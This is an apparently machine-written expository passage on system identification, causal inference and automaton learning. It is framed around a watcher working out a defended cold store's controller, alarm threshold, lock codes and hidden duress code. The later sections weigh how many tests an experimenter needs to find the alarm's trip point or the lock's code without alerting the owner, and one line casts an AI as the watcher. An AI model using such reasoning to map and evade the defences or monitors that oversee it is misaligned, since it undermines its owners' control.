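Good regulation can make an outside signal more informative. Gustavsson and colleagues looked for the most accurate experiment on a first-order process when the variation in its output is limited. Except in a special case, the best experiments all used feedback. One of them cancelled the lingering effects of past disturbances and used the rest of the permitted variation for a test signal. So feedback conceals a process only while nothing else moves the input. An owner who holds the store tightly at −20 °C but tests it with small random changes in power is running something close to the ideal experiment for a watcher.

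### Elaborate controllers

The rule u(t) = −k y(t) conceals a and b partly because it is so simple. Suppose the controller instead responds to the temperature of an hour earlier, u(t) = −0.8 y(t−1). The store's equation becomes

y(t+1) = a y(t) − 0.8b y(t−1) + e(t)

The effects of the insulation and the compressor now arrive at different times, so the watcher can separate them even though nobody has changed a setting or added a signal. Store C gives the coefficients 0.9 and −0.4, and store D gives 0.7 and −0.2. In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) worked out exactly when this separation is possible for processes with one input and one output under a constant, noise-free linear controller.

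The delayed controller lets the watcher identify the process only if the process's own memory is short. If the store's temperature could also depend directly on its temperature two hours before, with a coefficient a₂, the data would determine only a and a₂ − 0.8b. A store with a = 0.9, a₂ = −0.2 and b = 0.25 would then produce the same record as store C. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that the watcher must know in advance how far back the memory reaches, because the data cannot show whether the assumed length is right.

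*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) extends this result to processes with several inputs and outputs. If the watcher's model is correct and identifiable, chance disturbances alone determine every parameter, provided the constant controller is complex enough relative to the model. The required complexity depends only on the model, not on the true values of its parameters. *Identification and the information matrix* (Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, 2009) describes a precise trade-off, in which a more complex controller reduces how rich the outside signals must be.

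Bazanella and colleagues warn that an observer who relies on disturbances alone to identify a system may have to collect a great deal of data to reach a given accuracy, and that outside signals reduce the amount needed. Those signals need not reach every part of the system. In a simulation of a process with two inputs and two outputs, they varied only one of the two set values and still estimated all six unknown parameters to roughly the accuracy they wanted from 1,000 readings. If two cold rooms are linked, holding one room's set temperature constant does not necessarily prevent an observer from estimating that room's parameters when the other room's set temperature keeps changing.

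### Nonlinear processes and faulty thermometers

Errors in the thermometer cause a further difficulty, because the controller reacts to them as if they were real changes of temperature. If the thermometer reads too high, the compressor cools harder, and the same error appears in both the output and the input. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, point out that a model fitted directly to such data can miss the true process even with an infinite record. A neural network can represent far more processes than the equation for the cold store, but that flexibility does not prevent this. The watcher needs an accurate model of the noise, or a method that works without one.

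*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this problem for an experimenter who knows the controller and can add a test signal to the input. The method learns how the output responds to the test signal, which is independent of the thermometer's errors, and then uses the known controller to work out the process. If the process and controller are both linear, the method identifies the process correctly given enough data, even when the model of the noise is wrong. If they are nonlinear, it reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. When the thermometer's errors are small, the remaining distortion grows with the square of their size, so halving the errors cuts the distortion to about a quarter. In experiments, the method identified unstable processes on which simpler methods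 diverged. A passive watcher can't use it unless the owner publishes the controller's rule and happens to vary something the watcher can see.

In *Controlled Excitation for Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Saturated Outputs*, Annabi, Pomet and colleagues (2026) rely even more on choosing the inputs. Their sensors saturate, like a needle that stops at the end of its dial, and the sensors' signals are combined in unknown proportions. They calculate inputs that drive the system into regions where each sensor's saturated value is known in advance. This lets them recover the proportions exactly with only partial knowledge of how the system moves. A controller that keeps a store near −20 °C would normally keep it away from such extremes.

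### Controllers designed to conceal

Engineers developed most of this theory to identify processes, but a system's owner can use it to prevent identification. Mao and He (2023), in *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics*, assume an adversary who passively records a system's inputs and outputs and uses the best possible method of identification. They aim to keep the adversary from learning either the system's parameters or how it would respond to other inputs, since the latter is often all an attacker needs. For linear systems in which the inputs affect every part and every part affects the outputs, they prove that a controller achieves this if and only if it is *low-rank*, which roughly means that its commands vary in fewer independent ways than they could. They also note that adding noise to the controller, a common proposal, may not stop the adversary's estimates from converging on the truth.

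Mao and He look for the controller that regulates best among those that conceal the system, and it may regulate worse than the best controller overall. A cold store, for example, might have to run its compressors in fixed proportion even when one corner is warmer than the rest. The owner also can't retune the controller, because these results apply only if it stays constant.

Another option is to disguise the output. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes a filter that adds an auxiliary signal to a system's output to protect the equations that describe the system. A feedback term in the controller compensates for the added signal, so the controller works as well as before. This protects against someone who intercepts the readings on their way from the store. It wouldn't protect against a camera pointed at the thermometer, because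 the filter doesn't change the store's actual temperature.

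## Correlations that do not reveal their causes

Kennaway's controller showed almost no correlation with the quantity it controlled. The more familiar problem is the reverse, where two parts of a system are closely correlated but an observer can't tell from the record which one affects the other, or whether either does.

Suppose the cold store's status light is on whenever the bolt is locked and off whenever it is open, that each state occurs half the time, and that there is no visible delay between the two changes. Most obviously, the bolt could switch the light. The light could also drive the bolt through a photocell facing the lamp, or a hidden control unit could send the same signal to both. The camera's record would be the same in all three cases.

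### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define a *structural causal model* as having one equation for each observed variable. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background variables, which come from outside the model and take their values by chance, with given probabilities. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's *causal graph*, which they assume has no loops.

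Let L = 1 when the light is on and B = 1 when the bolt is locked, and let U be the result of a hidden fair coin flip. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Forcing the light on, written do(L = 1), replaces the light's equation with L = 1.

| Mechanism | Equations | Chance of a locked bolt when the light is seen on | Chance of a locked bolt when the light is forced on | Chance of a lit light when the bolt is forced shut |
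|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light drives bolt | L = U, B = L | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bolt drives light | B = U, L = B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hidden common cause | L = U, B = U | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Repeatedly forcing the light on would show whether the light drives the bolt. If it doesn't, someone must also force the bolt to find out which of the other two mechanisms is correct.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal question, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, an observer asks how likely the bolt is to be locked, given that the light is on. At the second, the observer asks how likely the bolt would be to be locked if someone forced the light on. Questions at the third level, called *counterfactual*, are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

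Even perfect experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the patients who would have died without it and kill the rest. A treated patient who died would have died anyway under the first explanation, but would have lived without the treatment under the second. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

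### Confounders

The hidden control unit is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even though neither affects the other. A confounder can also distort how a real effect appears, and even reverse its apparent sign. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But only 25 per cent of all patients would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent if nobody did.

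Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give the general form of the discrepancy. Let u be a hidden type of patient, a the treatment and y the outcome. Then

P(y | a) = Σ P(u | a) P(y | a, u)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(u) P(y | a, u)

where each sum runs over the types. Both lines use the same response of each type to the treatment. They differ only in the weights: the first uses the mix of types among patients who happened to receive the treatment, and the second uses the mix in the whole population. More patients would make the estimate of the first line more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

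### Graphs that imply the same record

With more than two variables, a watcher can sometimes infer the direction of causation from the record. Suppose the store's door opens only for deliveries and inspections, which are independent of each other. If the door opened on a day with no delivery, there must have been an inspection. So deliveries and inspections become dependent once the watcher takes the door into account. Two unlinked causes of a common effect produce this pattern, but a chain or a common cause does not, so the watcher can infer that deliveries and inspections both cause the door to open.

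Most other arrangements are less revealing. Suppose a keypad signal moves the bolt, the bolt switches the light, and each link gives the opposite result one time in ten. The signal and the light are correlated, but once the watcher knows the state of the bolt, the signal doesn't help predict the light. The same is true of the reversed chain, from light to bolt to signal. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. If there are no hidden common causes, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same common effects of unlinked causes. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes.

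Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of chains like these to show that equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same intervention. If the signal is on half the time, both chains can produce the same record. With the signal forced on, the light comes on with probability 0.82 in the forward chain (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5 in the reversed one.

Even to identify the right class, the watcher must assume that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, a condition called *faithfulness*. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a well-known result that, for any given graph, violations have probability zero if the model's parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution. This gives little assurance about a defended system, because its parameters weren't drawn that way. Engineers tune controllers to cancel disturbances,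 and Kennaway's example shows how cancellation can hide a direct link.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In the *causal hierarchy theorem*, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered.

Observation alone can never establish how a system would respond to every intervention, because for any mechanism, another would produce the same record and respond differently to some intervention. When some observed variables depend on one another, the other mechanism can be a single hidden cause that sets all their values, as the control unit does for the light and the bolt. The hidden cause can produce each combination of values as often as it appears in the record, yet forcing one variable would never affect another.

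If no variable depends on another, the proof adds a causal link that has no effect during observation. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins that have no effect on each other. A rival model can be built from two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, with X = 1 when they match and Y = U₁. An added rule sets Y to 1 if X = 1 while U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without intervention, this rule never applies, because X is 0 whenever the hidden coins differ, so the rival produces the same record as the two independent coins. But forcing X to 1 in the rival raises the probability that Y = 1 from a half to three-quarters.

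The word "almost" matters only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one in which experiments answer every counterfactual question. Such models do exist, and Ibeling and Icard point out that every fully deterministic system with finitely many variables is one. They also proved that even infinitely many ideal experiments cannot verify an assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference.

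"Almost every" refers to a mathematical space of models, not a survey of real machines. An electronic lock that works as designed is nearly deterministic, so a person who had tested it thoroughly could probably say what it would have done last night if someone had entered a different code. This doesn't help someone who has only watched the lock, because in every model, observations alone leave the effects of intervening undetermined.

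Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem. A particular question may be answerable from a lower level, and an assumption about the mechanism may close the gap.

The record can also narrow an answer to a range without fixing it, which is called *partial identification*. If someone forced the light on, half the time it would have been on anyway, so forcing it would change nothing and the bolt would be locked. The record doesn't show what forcing it would do the other half of the time, so the probability of a locked bolt is between 0.5 and 1. The three mechanisms in the table reach both ends of that range. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) derives ranges for sequences of decisions that hold however strong the confounding is, and uses them to find places where a simulation of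 a real system must be wrong. A watcher could similarly reject some theories of the store without being able to settle on one.

### How many experiments it takes

An observer who can intervene needs few experiments to recover a causal graph. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that if the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough for N variables, and in the worst case no fewer will do. For 16 variables, that is 5 experiments. The worst case rises to 7 if the experimenter can randomise at most four variables at a time, and to 15 if they can randomise only one.

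The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of variables because one experiment can test many pairs. Randomising one variable of a pair shows whether it affects the other. If the 16 variables are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, the first experiment can randomise those whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair has an experiment that randomises exactly one of its members. If this has no effect on the other member, either the influence runs the other way or there is no direct link. The fifth experiment, passive observation, shows which pairs are linked.

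Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data. They also assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment. For systems of N variables with hidden common causes, they conjectured that N experiments on one variable each are always enough, or 2 log₂(N) experiments if the experimenter can randomise several variables at once. With two variables, the light and the bolt, both formulas give two experiments, as in the table.

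An owner therefore can't rely on a large number of parts to slow an experimenter down, since doubling the number adds only one experiment. But each experiment must run long enough to measure the dependences, and the fastest schedule requires controlling half the system's parts at a time, which in a cold store would probably be enough access to open it without experimenting.

An experimenter may not need to identify the whole causal graph. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) require only that the remaining candidate models agree on every intervention of interest. Their procedure starts with all the candidates that fit the record. It tries an intervention on which they disagree, discards those that predicted the wrong outcome, and repeats until the remaining models agree on every permitted intervention.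 If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining models predict the outcomes of those interventions correctly.

One test of the procedure used neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network must report whether that one is 5 or more. In the ordinary images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after a change to a single digit, they disagreed with the intended rule 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to read colour instead of shape. An auditor who saw only ordinary images could not have discovered this. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish how a network would respond to small changes, and its conclusions were correct whenever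 the candidates included the correct one.

The procedure failed on networks with internal wiring that none of the candidates allowed for. When it could also set an internal part of these networks and had the largest budget, 97 per cent of its runs ended in a false guarantee. It tests only where the candidates differ, so it missed a mistake they all shared. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees. An unusual design can therefore mislead someone who considers only the usual ones, even if they can experiment on the system.

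### Replacing the experiment with an assumption

A watcher who can't intervene may still be able to work out what an intervention would do, given the right knowledge of the mechanism. The most common method is *back-door adjustment*. A back-door path from X to Y is a chain of links that starts with an arrow into X, such as a path through a common cause. If recorded variables Z block all such paths, and X affects none of them, then

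P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the drug example, the symptom blocks the only back-door path, because doctors respond to the symptom and not to the resistance itself. About 24 per cent of patients have the symptom. All the treated patients with it survive, compared with 1.6 per cent of those without it. The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which is the true survival rate if everyone takes the drug.

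Inferring an action's effect from a record of past actions and outcomes requires assuming, as Taufiq states, that whoever chose the actions used no information about the outcome that is missing from the record. Owners of defended systems routinely violate this assumption. Suppose a tip-off about burglars leads the owner both to send inspectors and to change the keypad code. A watcher who doesn't know about the tip-off might conclude that inspections cause code changes.

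*Front-door adjustment* allows a hidden common cause of X and Y if X affects Y only through a recorded intermediate step Z. Suppose the watcher wants to know whether entering a code draws the bolt. The owner's presence is a confounder, because the owner enters codes and also sometimes draws the bolt by hand. If the code works only by starting a motor that the watcher can hear, the watcher can measure how codes affect the motor, then how the motor affects the bolt, and combine the two:

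P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

The outer sum is over the states of the motor, and the inner sum is over whether someone entered a code. The formula requires that nothing hidden affects both the code and the motor, or affects both the motor and the bolt except through the code. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that the formula also holds under weaker conditions, but Z must still intercept every directed path from X to Y.

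They also assume that every combination of values sometimes occurs. A good lock violates this assumption. If the motor runs when, and only when, someone enters a code, the watcher has no record of what the bolt does when the motor runs without a code, which the formula needs. The light and bolt also violate it, because they always agree. Reliable parts can therefore protect a mechanism from this kind of inference, unless occasional faults produce the missing combinations.

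A watcher who doesn't record the confounder can sometimes reconstruct it. Sood and Shah discuss populations with a few hidden types, such as patients with two kinds of diabetes. With enough repeated observations of each individual, the watcher can sort them by their patterns of behaviour and estimate the effect of treatment within each type. This requires a known limit on the number of types, and in the simplest version each type must sometimes receive each treatment. A chain of a thousand cold stores built to three designs might meet these conditions, but a single store with an unusual owner would not.

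Assumptions about chance disturbances can also determine the direction of a causal arrow. Let X and E each be −1 or 1, decided by separate fair coins, and let Y = X + E. Subtracting X from Y leaves E, which is independent of X, as expected if X causes Y. In the reverse direction, the best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The error therefore depends on Y, so Y cannot be the cause in a linear model with an independent disturbance. If X and E had bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions instead, both directions would fit equally well.

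Ibeling and Icard note that observation alone is enough to learn any linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model (LiNGAM) that has no hidden common causes. Few defended systems meet these conditions as a whole. An alarm threshold is not linear, a controller feeds effects back to their causes, and an owner's private decisions are hidden common causes. Heat leaking from one room to another comes closer to meeting the conditions.

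### Changes that the watcher did not make

The assumptions so far apply to a system that runs the same way throughout. If something in it changes, the watcher may learn more, as with the compressor's controller settings.

Suppose the status light is wrong one time in ten, and the owner keeps the bolt locked half the time in summer and 80 per cent of the time in winter. When the bolt is locked, the light is on 90 per cent of the time in both seasons. When the light is on, the bolt is locked 90 per cent of the time in summer and 97 per cent in winter. Only the second relationship changes with the season, which suggests that the light does not drive the bolt, provided the seasons changed only one part of the mechanism. The figures would also fit a hidden unit that drives the light and that the bolt follows exactly. If the light were never wrong, both relationships would hold 100 per cent of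 the time in every season, and the watcher would learn nothing from comparing them.

Khanzadeh and colleagues found that a little variation of this kind greatly reduced error. When they gave one digit in ten a random colour in the training images, the networks' error after single-digit changes fell from 26 to 3 per cent.

Accidents can also serve as natural experiments. If the status light burns out and the bolt still locks and unlocks as before, the light was not driving the bolt. A natural experiment can also use an *instrument*, an outside influence that shifts a variable without fully determining it, as rainfall shifts supply in Koopmans's market. According to Sood and Shah, a valid instrument must affect the supposed cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and share no hidden causes with the outcome.

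Suppose the watcher wants to know how much electricity the store uses for each delivery, but the manager accepts more deliveries when the store is running cold. On days when a nearby bridge is closed for repairs, the store receives an average of one delivery instead of three and uses 6 kilowatt-hours less. If each delivery has the same effect, it uses 3 kilowatt-hours. The inference fails if the bridge tends to close in storms, because colder weather also reduces the store's electricity use. An owner can't do much about bridges, weather or power cuts, so a patient watcher will probably find outside events to use as instruments for studying a store's physical parts. A keypad code is safer from this method because events like a bridge closure don't change it.

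The owner's own actions may serve as an experiment for the watcher. Zhang (2026), in *The Structural Failure of Passive Observation and Recovery by Source-Independent Action*, proves that observers can recover the effects of actions when the source that selects the actions is independent of the system's hidden state. If the source depends on the hidden state, there is some mechanism that will mislead the observer, and the worst-case error equals the degree of dependence. The cold store's owner picks inspection days by lot, which makes the source independent. If guards patrol more often in the week after an inspection, the watcher can conclude that inspections cause the extra patrols. If the owner sent inspectors only when something seemed wrong, the watcher could not conclude this, because the same problem might have prompted both the inspection and the patrols. But anyone who could see the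 warning signs could then predict the next visit.

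## States that never occur while anyone is watching

A watcher can wait for a bridge to close or for the owner to retune the compressor, but waiting may reveal nothing about parts of a defended system that act only in conditions that never arise in ordinary running. The cold store's alarm is one such part, since the air there has never warmed past −15 °C.

An alarm in effect follows a rule that determines whether it rings in each condition the store could be in. The record shows what the alarm did only in the conditions that arose. It might ring above −10 °C, or only if the door has also been open for five minutes, or never, because somebody has cut a wire. To infer what it would do in other conditions, the watcher must assume some regularity, such as a single trip temperature that never changes. The watcher could then infer from silence at −16 °C that the alarm would stay silent at any colder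 temperature. With no such assumption, the watcher can't even infer that it would stay silent at −16 °C a month later.

A heat alarm's silence doesn't show that it works, so owners test it. If they do this on camera, an AI can see how the alarm responds without having to trigger it. But if the owner only presses a test button, the AI learns that the siren sounds, not what temperature would set it off.

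### A thousand quiet days

Silence does limit how often the alarm trips in ordinary conditions. Suppose it trips with the same probability p every day, independently of other days. The probability of n quiet days in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: if something has not happened in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. The confidence refers to the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this quiet would turn up less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because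 nothing has yet gone wrong.

A thousand quiet days therefore put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the daily rate. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the same figure for a side effect that none of 1,000 patients had. A rate of 0.3 per cent a day is about one trip a year, so nearly three years of silence can't rule out an alarm that trips that often, at this level of confidence. Ruling out one that trips once a decade would take about thirty years.

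The calculation also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule points out, so the bound applies only to days like the thousand in the record. Suppose none of them included a power cut, and let s be the probability that the alarm trips during one. Then s could be anything from 0 to 1, because the record contains no trials of it. The record is consistent with an alarm that trips in every power cut and with one that somebody has disconnected. If there had been 20 power cuts, all of them silent, s would be at most about 14 per cent, and the other 980 days would not tighten that bound. A break-in is more like a power cut than an ordinary day, because an intruder creates conditions that the record lacks.

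The watcher could use Bayes' rule instead of a confidence bound, but the result would depend heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that when the count is zero, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting results. For example, after 1,000 quiet days, a prior that treats every daily rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable puts the chance of a trip tomorrow at 1 in 1,002. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it at 1 in 2,002. Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may distort later calculations. A watcher who did this would expect three trips in the next 1,000 days after seeing none in the last 1,000. They recommend using a prior that reflects everything one knows.

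### A state behind one exact sequence

The keypad lock on the store's door is a simpler example than the alarm. It is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Suppose the lock takes six digits at a time and opens only if all six are right. There are a million possible codes, but the lock needs only 12 states: the start, the open state, and ten that record how many digits someone has entered and whether they have all been right so far. Each extra digit in the code adds two states and multiplies the number of possible codes by ten.

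A dummy keypad that has one state and always stays shut gives the same outputs as this lock until someone enters the correct code. The mathematician Edward Moore used a machine like this combination lock in 1956 to show how long an experiment on an unknown automaton may have to be. He also proved that no finite experiment can identify an automaton without a known limit on its number of states. For any automaton and any finite experiment on it, some other automaton would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. So even someone who has tried all million codes can't rule out a second code of twenty digits.

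Watching a lock in use doesn't reveal codes that nobody enters. Some alarm panels accept a duress code, which opens the door as usual but silently calls for help. A camera pointed at the keypad would record the ordinary code the first time anyone used it. But even after a thousand uses of that code, the footage would be the same whether or not a duress code existed.

Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, measure how hard an automaton's states are to reach by its *cover time*, the number of random inputs needed for at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting state. The cover time is 1 for the dummy keypad and about 4 million key presses for the lock. They prove that an experimenter can learn an automaton exactly, in time that grows only as a power of the cover time, without a reset button or help from anyone who knows the automaton.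 A second version of the method works even if some outputs are wrong at random.

However, the experimenter must know an upper limit on the cover time beforehand. Ron and Rubinfeld note that no efficient experiment can approximate the cover time, because a combination lock is hard to tell from a one-state machine. Unless the experimenter can search for a very long time, only the machine's design can therefore assure them that it has no secret state.

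### Learning from a record

Many machines pass through all their states in ordinary use. Suppose the watcher has a record of every button pressed on a control panel and every lamp that lit. Some automaton always fits such a record, because you can give each moment its own state, but that automaton would predict nothing new. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest automaton that fits. *Minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) formulates this as the problem of deciding whether any automaton with n or fewer states agrees with the data.

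Gold proved in 1978 that this question is NP-hard. A method that always answered it quickly could also be used to solve a large class of scheduling, routing and packing problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast general method for those. *Learning from positive and negative examples* gives a new proof for machines with only two inputs. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the problem is still NP-hard when the data are one continuous run of a machine with two inputs and two outputs, which is close to what a camera would record.

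It is hard to decide at which moments the machine was in the same state. Two moments can't share a state if the same later inputs led to different outputs. An earlier proof that Dumitru and colleagues review turns this into a colouring problem, which is like timetabling exams in as few slots as possible when exams with a student in common must go in different slots.

The machine built from the timetable has one button for each exam and one for each clash between two exams. Its lamp starts lit, and pressing an exam's button turns it off. Pressing a clash's button next relights the lamp if the first button was for one of the two exams, and leaves the lamp off if the first button was for the other. Clashing exams must therefore lead to different states, while exams that don't clash may share one. If the exams need K slots, the smallest machine has K + 1 states, counting the starting state. Anyone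 who could always find the smallest machine quickly could also find the best timetable quickly. Dumitru and colleagues join many short runs into one using long repeated inputs that force any sufficiently small machine back to the same state.

Accepting a machine that is only nearly the smallest doesn't make the problem easier in general. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that no fast method can guarantee a machine whose size is within any fixed power of the minimum, unless every problem in Gold's class has a fast solution. Dumitru and colleagues extend this result to records of several complete runs, but leave open whether it holds for a single run.

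A method that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 quickly finds the smallest automaton consistent with the record, provided the record includes the response to every input sequence up to a sufficient length. Finding that automaton is NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those sequences is missing.

These results concern the worst case, and a capable reasoner may do well on ordinary machines. Ron and Rubinfeld cite work on learning automata from random inputs that the learner does not choose, when the outputs of the states are also random. The outputs of the store's lock are far from random, since 11 of its 12 states show the same one. For automata in general, even approximate learning from random examples is hard under the kind of assumptions that cryptography relies on.

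If nobody enters the correct code on camera, the smallest automaton that fits the record has one state and describes a dummy keypad that never opens anything. This automaton is easy to find but wrong, and an observer who prefers simple explanations will always choose it. The lock's protection therefore does not depend on the difficulty of Gold's problem, which is to find the smallest automaton that fits the observations.

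### Learning from queries

Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can avoid Gold's difficulty by asking two kinds of question, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input sequence and sees the final output. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton to a teacher, who either accepts it or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the automaton is wrong. With both kinds of query, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

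A panel has one button and one lamp. The lamp lights on the second press, goes out on the third, and lights again on the fifth, repeating every three presses. The learner isn't given this pattern but can restart the panel at any time. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a version of Angluin's algorithm in which the learner keeps a list of sequences that lead to different states and a list of tests that tell those states apart.

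1. Both lists begin with the empty sequence, which is no presses at all. The lamp is off after no presses and after one press, so the learner has no reason to separate them. It proposes a one-state machine whose lamp is always off.
2. The teacher rejects this and gives a counterexample: two presses light the lamp.
3. The learner finds the step at which its proposal fails. The proposal treats one press as leading back to the start, but a further press lights the lamp after one press and not at the start. "One press" therefore joins the list of states, and "press once more" joins the list of tests.
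4. The learner checks where each known state leads. Two presses give a lit lamp, which matches neither known state, so the learner adds a third. Three presses give the same results as the start.
5. The learner proposes a cycle of three states, and the teacher accepts it.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | First state |
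| 1 | Off | On | Second state |
| 2 | On | Off | Third state |
| 3 | Off | Off | Back in the first state |

The learner needed two proposals and five different experiments, ranging from no presses to four. The lecture notes prove that m proposals and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries are always enough for a machine with m states and k possible inputs, where n is the number of inputs in the longest counterexample.

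For the store's lock, with 12 states and ten digits, that comes to roughly 1,600 queries, although there are a million codes. The number is so low because the teacher reveals the code. When the learner proposes a keypad that never opens, every counterexample contains the correct code. Angluin's 1988 paper proves that without counterexamples, finding one secret string of n binary digits can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The same argument gives 999,999 for six decimal digits. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) adds that knowing a limit on the machine's size doesn't remove this obstacle. It also proves that equivalence queries alone aren't enough for fast learning, so the learner needs both kinds.

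At the cold store, only the owner or someone with the full design could act as the teacher. The usual substitute is to test a proposed model on random inputs, which Angluin's 1988 paper shows will probably yield an approximately correct automaton. By the rule of three, if the door stays shut for 3,000 codes chosen at random, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that the model "always shut" is wrong for at most 0.1 per cent of codes. The model is wrong for one code in a million, so it easily meets this standard, but it doesn't identify the code that opens the door.

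Ordinary machines are much easier to learn than locks. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* reports that in practical applications one or two inputs are often enough to distinguish any two states, and it gives an algorithm that needs no equivalence queries when the learner can rely on a limit to the number of inputs required. With a lock, the learner must enter the entire code to distinguish the starting state from the state after one wrong digit.

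Learning a system can take many queries even when no secret codes are involved. *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* reports using about 60 million to learn an industrial controller with 77 inputs and 3,410 states. At one query a second, that would take nearly two years. The researchers could also confirm the result by building a second model directly from the controller's software, which an outsider testing a defended system could not do.

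### Experiments on a system that reacts

Someone who works through the million codes one by one will need about 500,000 tries on average, which takes 58 days without a pause at ten seconds each. Most locks worth attacking would not allow that. If the lock records each wrong code and stops accepting entries after five, the experimenter has five chances in a million of opening it before the owner finds out. If the owner picks a new code at random after each lockout, earlier failures no longer rule out any codes, and the average number of tries needed rises to about a million.

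Angluin's algorithm assumes that the machine follows the same rules throughout and that the learner can return it to its starting state. Ron and Rubinfeld remove the need for a reset by using a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. Two presses are enough on the lamp panel. If the lamp is off then on, the machine has reached the third state; on then off means the first, and off twice means the second. But a homing sequence can't undo an owner's decision to change the code, move the alarm's threshold or post a guard. After such a change, some of what the experimenter has learned is out of date, and the owner knows that somebody is testing the store.

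The consequences of setting off a defence also affect how many tests an experimenter needs. Suppose the alarm trips at one of 150 temperatures, spaced a tenth of a degree apart from −14.9 °C to 0 °C. On a bench, where the alarm can trip without consequence, 8 tests are enough, because each can halve the remaining possibilities. The bench tests must use the store's own alarm, since another of the same model would not have the owner's setting. In the store, each trip may bring the owner, and an inspector might arrive on any day. An experimenter who can risk only two trips may need 17 tests. With one trip, the only sure method is to warm the air a tenth of a degree at a time, which may take 149 tests, and each step warms the medicines further. An experimenter who can't risk tripping the alarm at all can learn only that the trip temperature is above the warmest air tried so far, a one-sided limit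 like the one already obtained from the camera.

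## Secrets kept by missing information and secrets kept by hard computation

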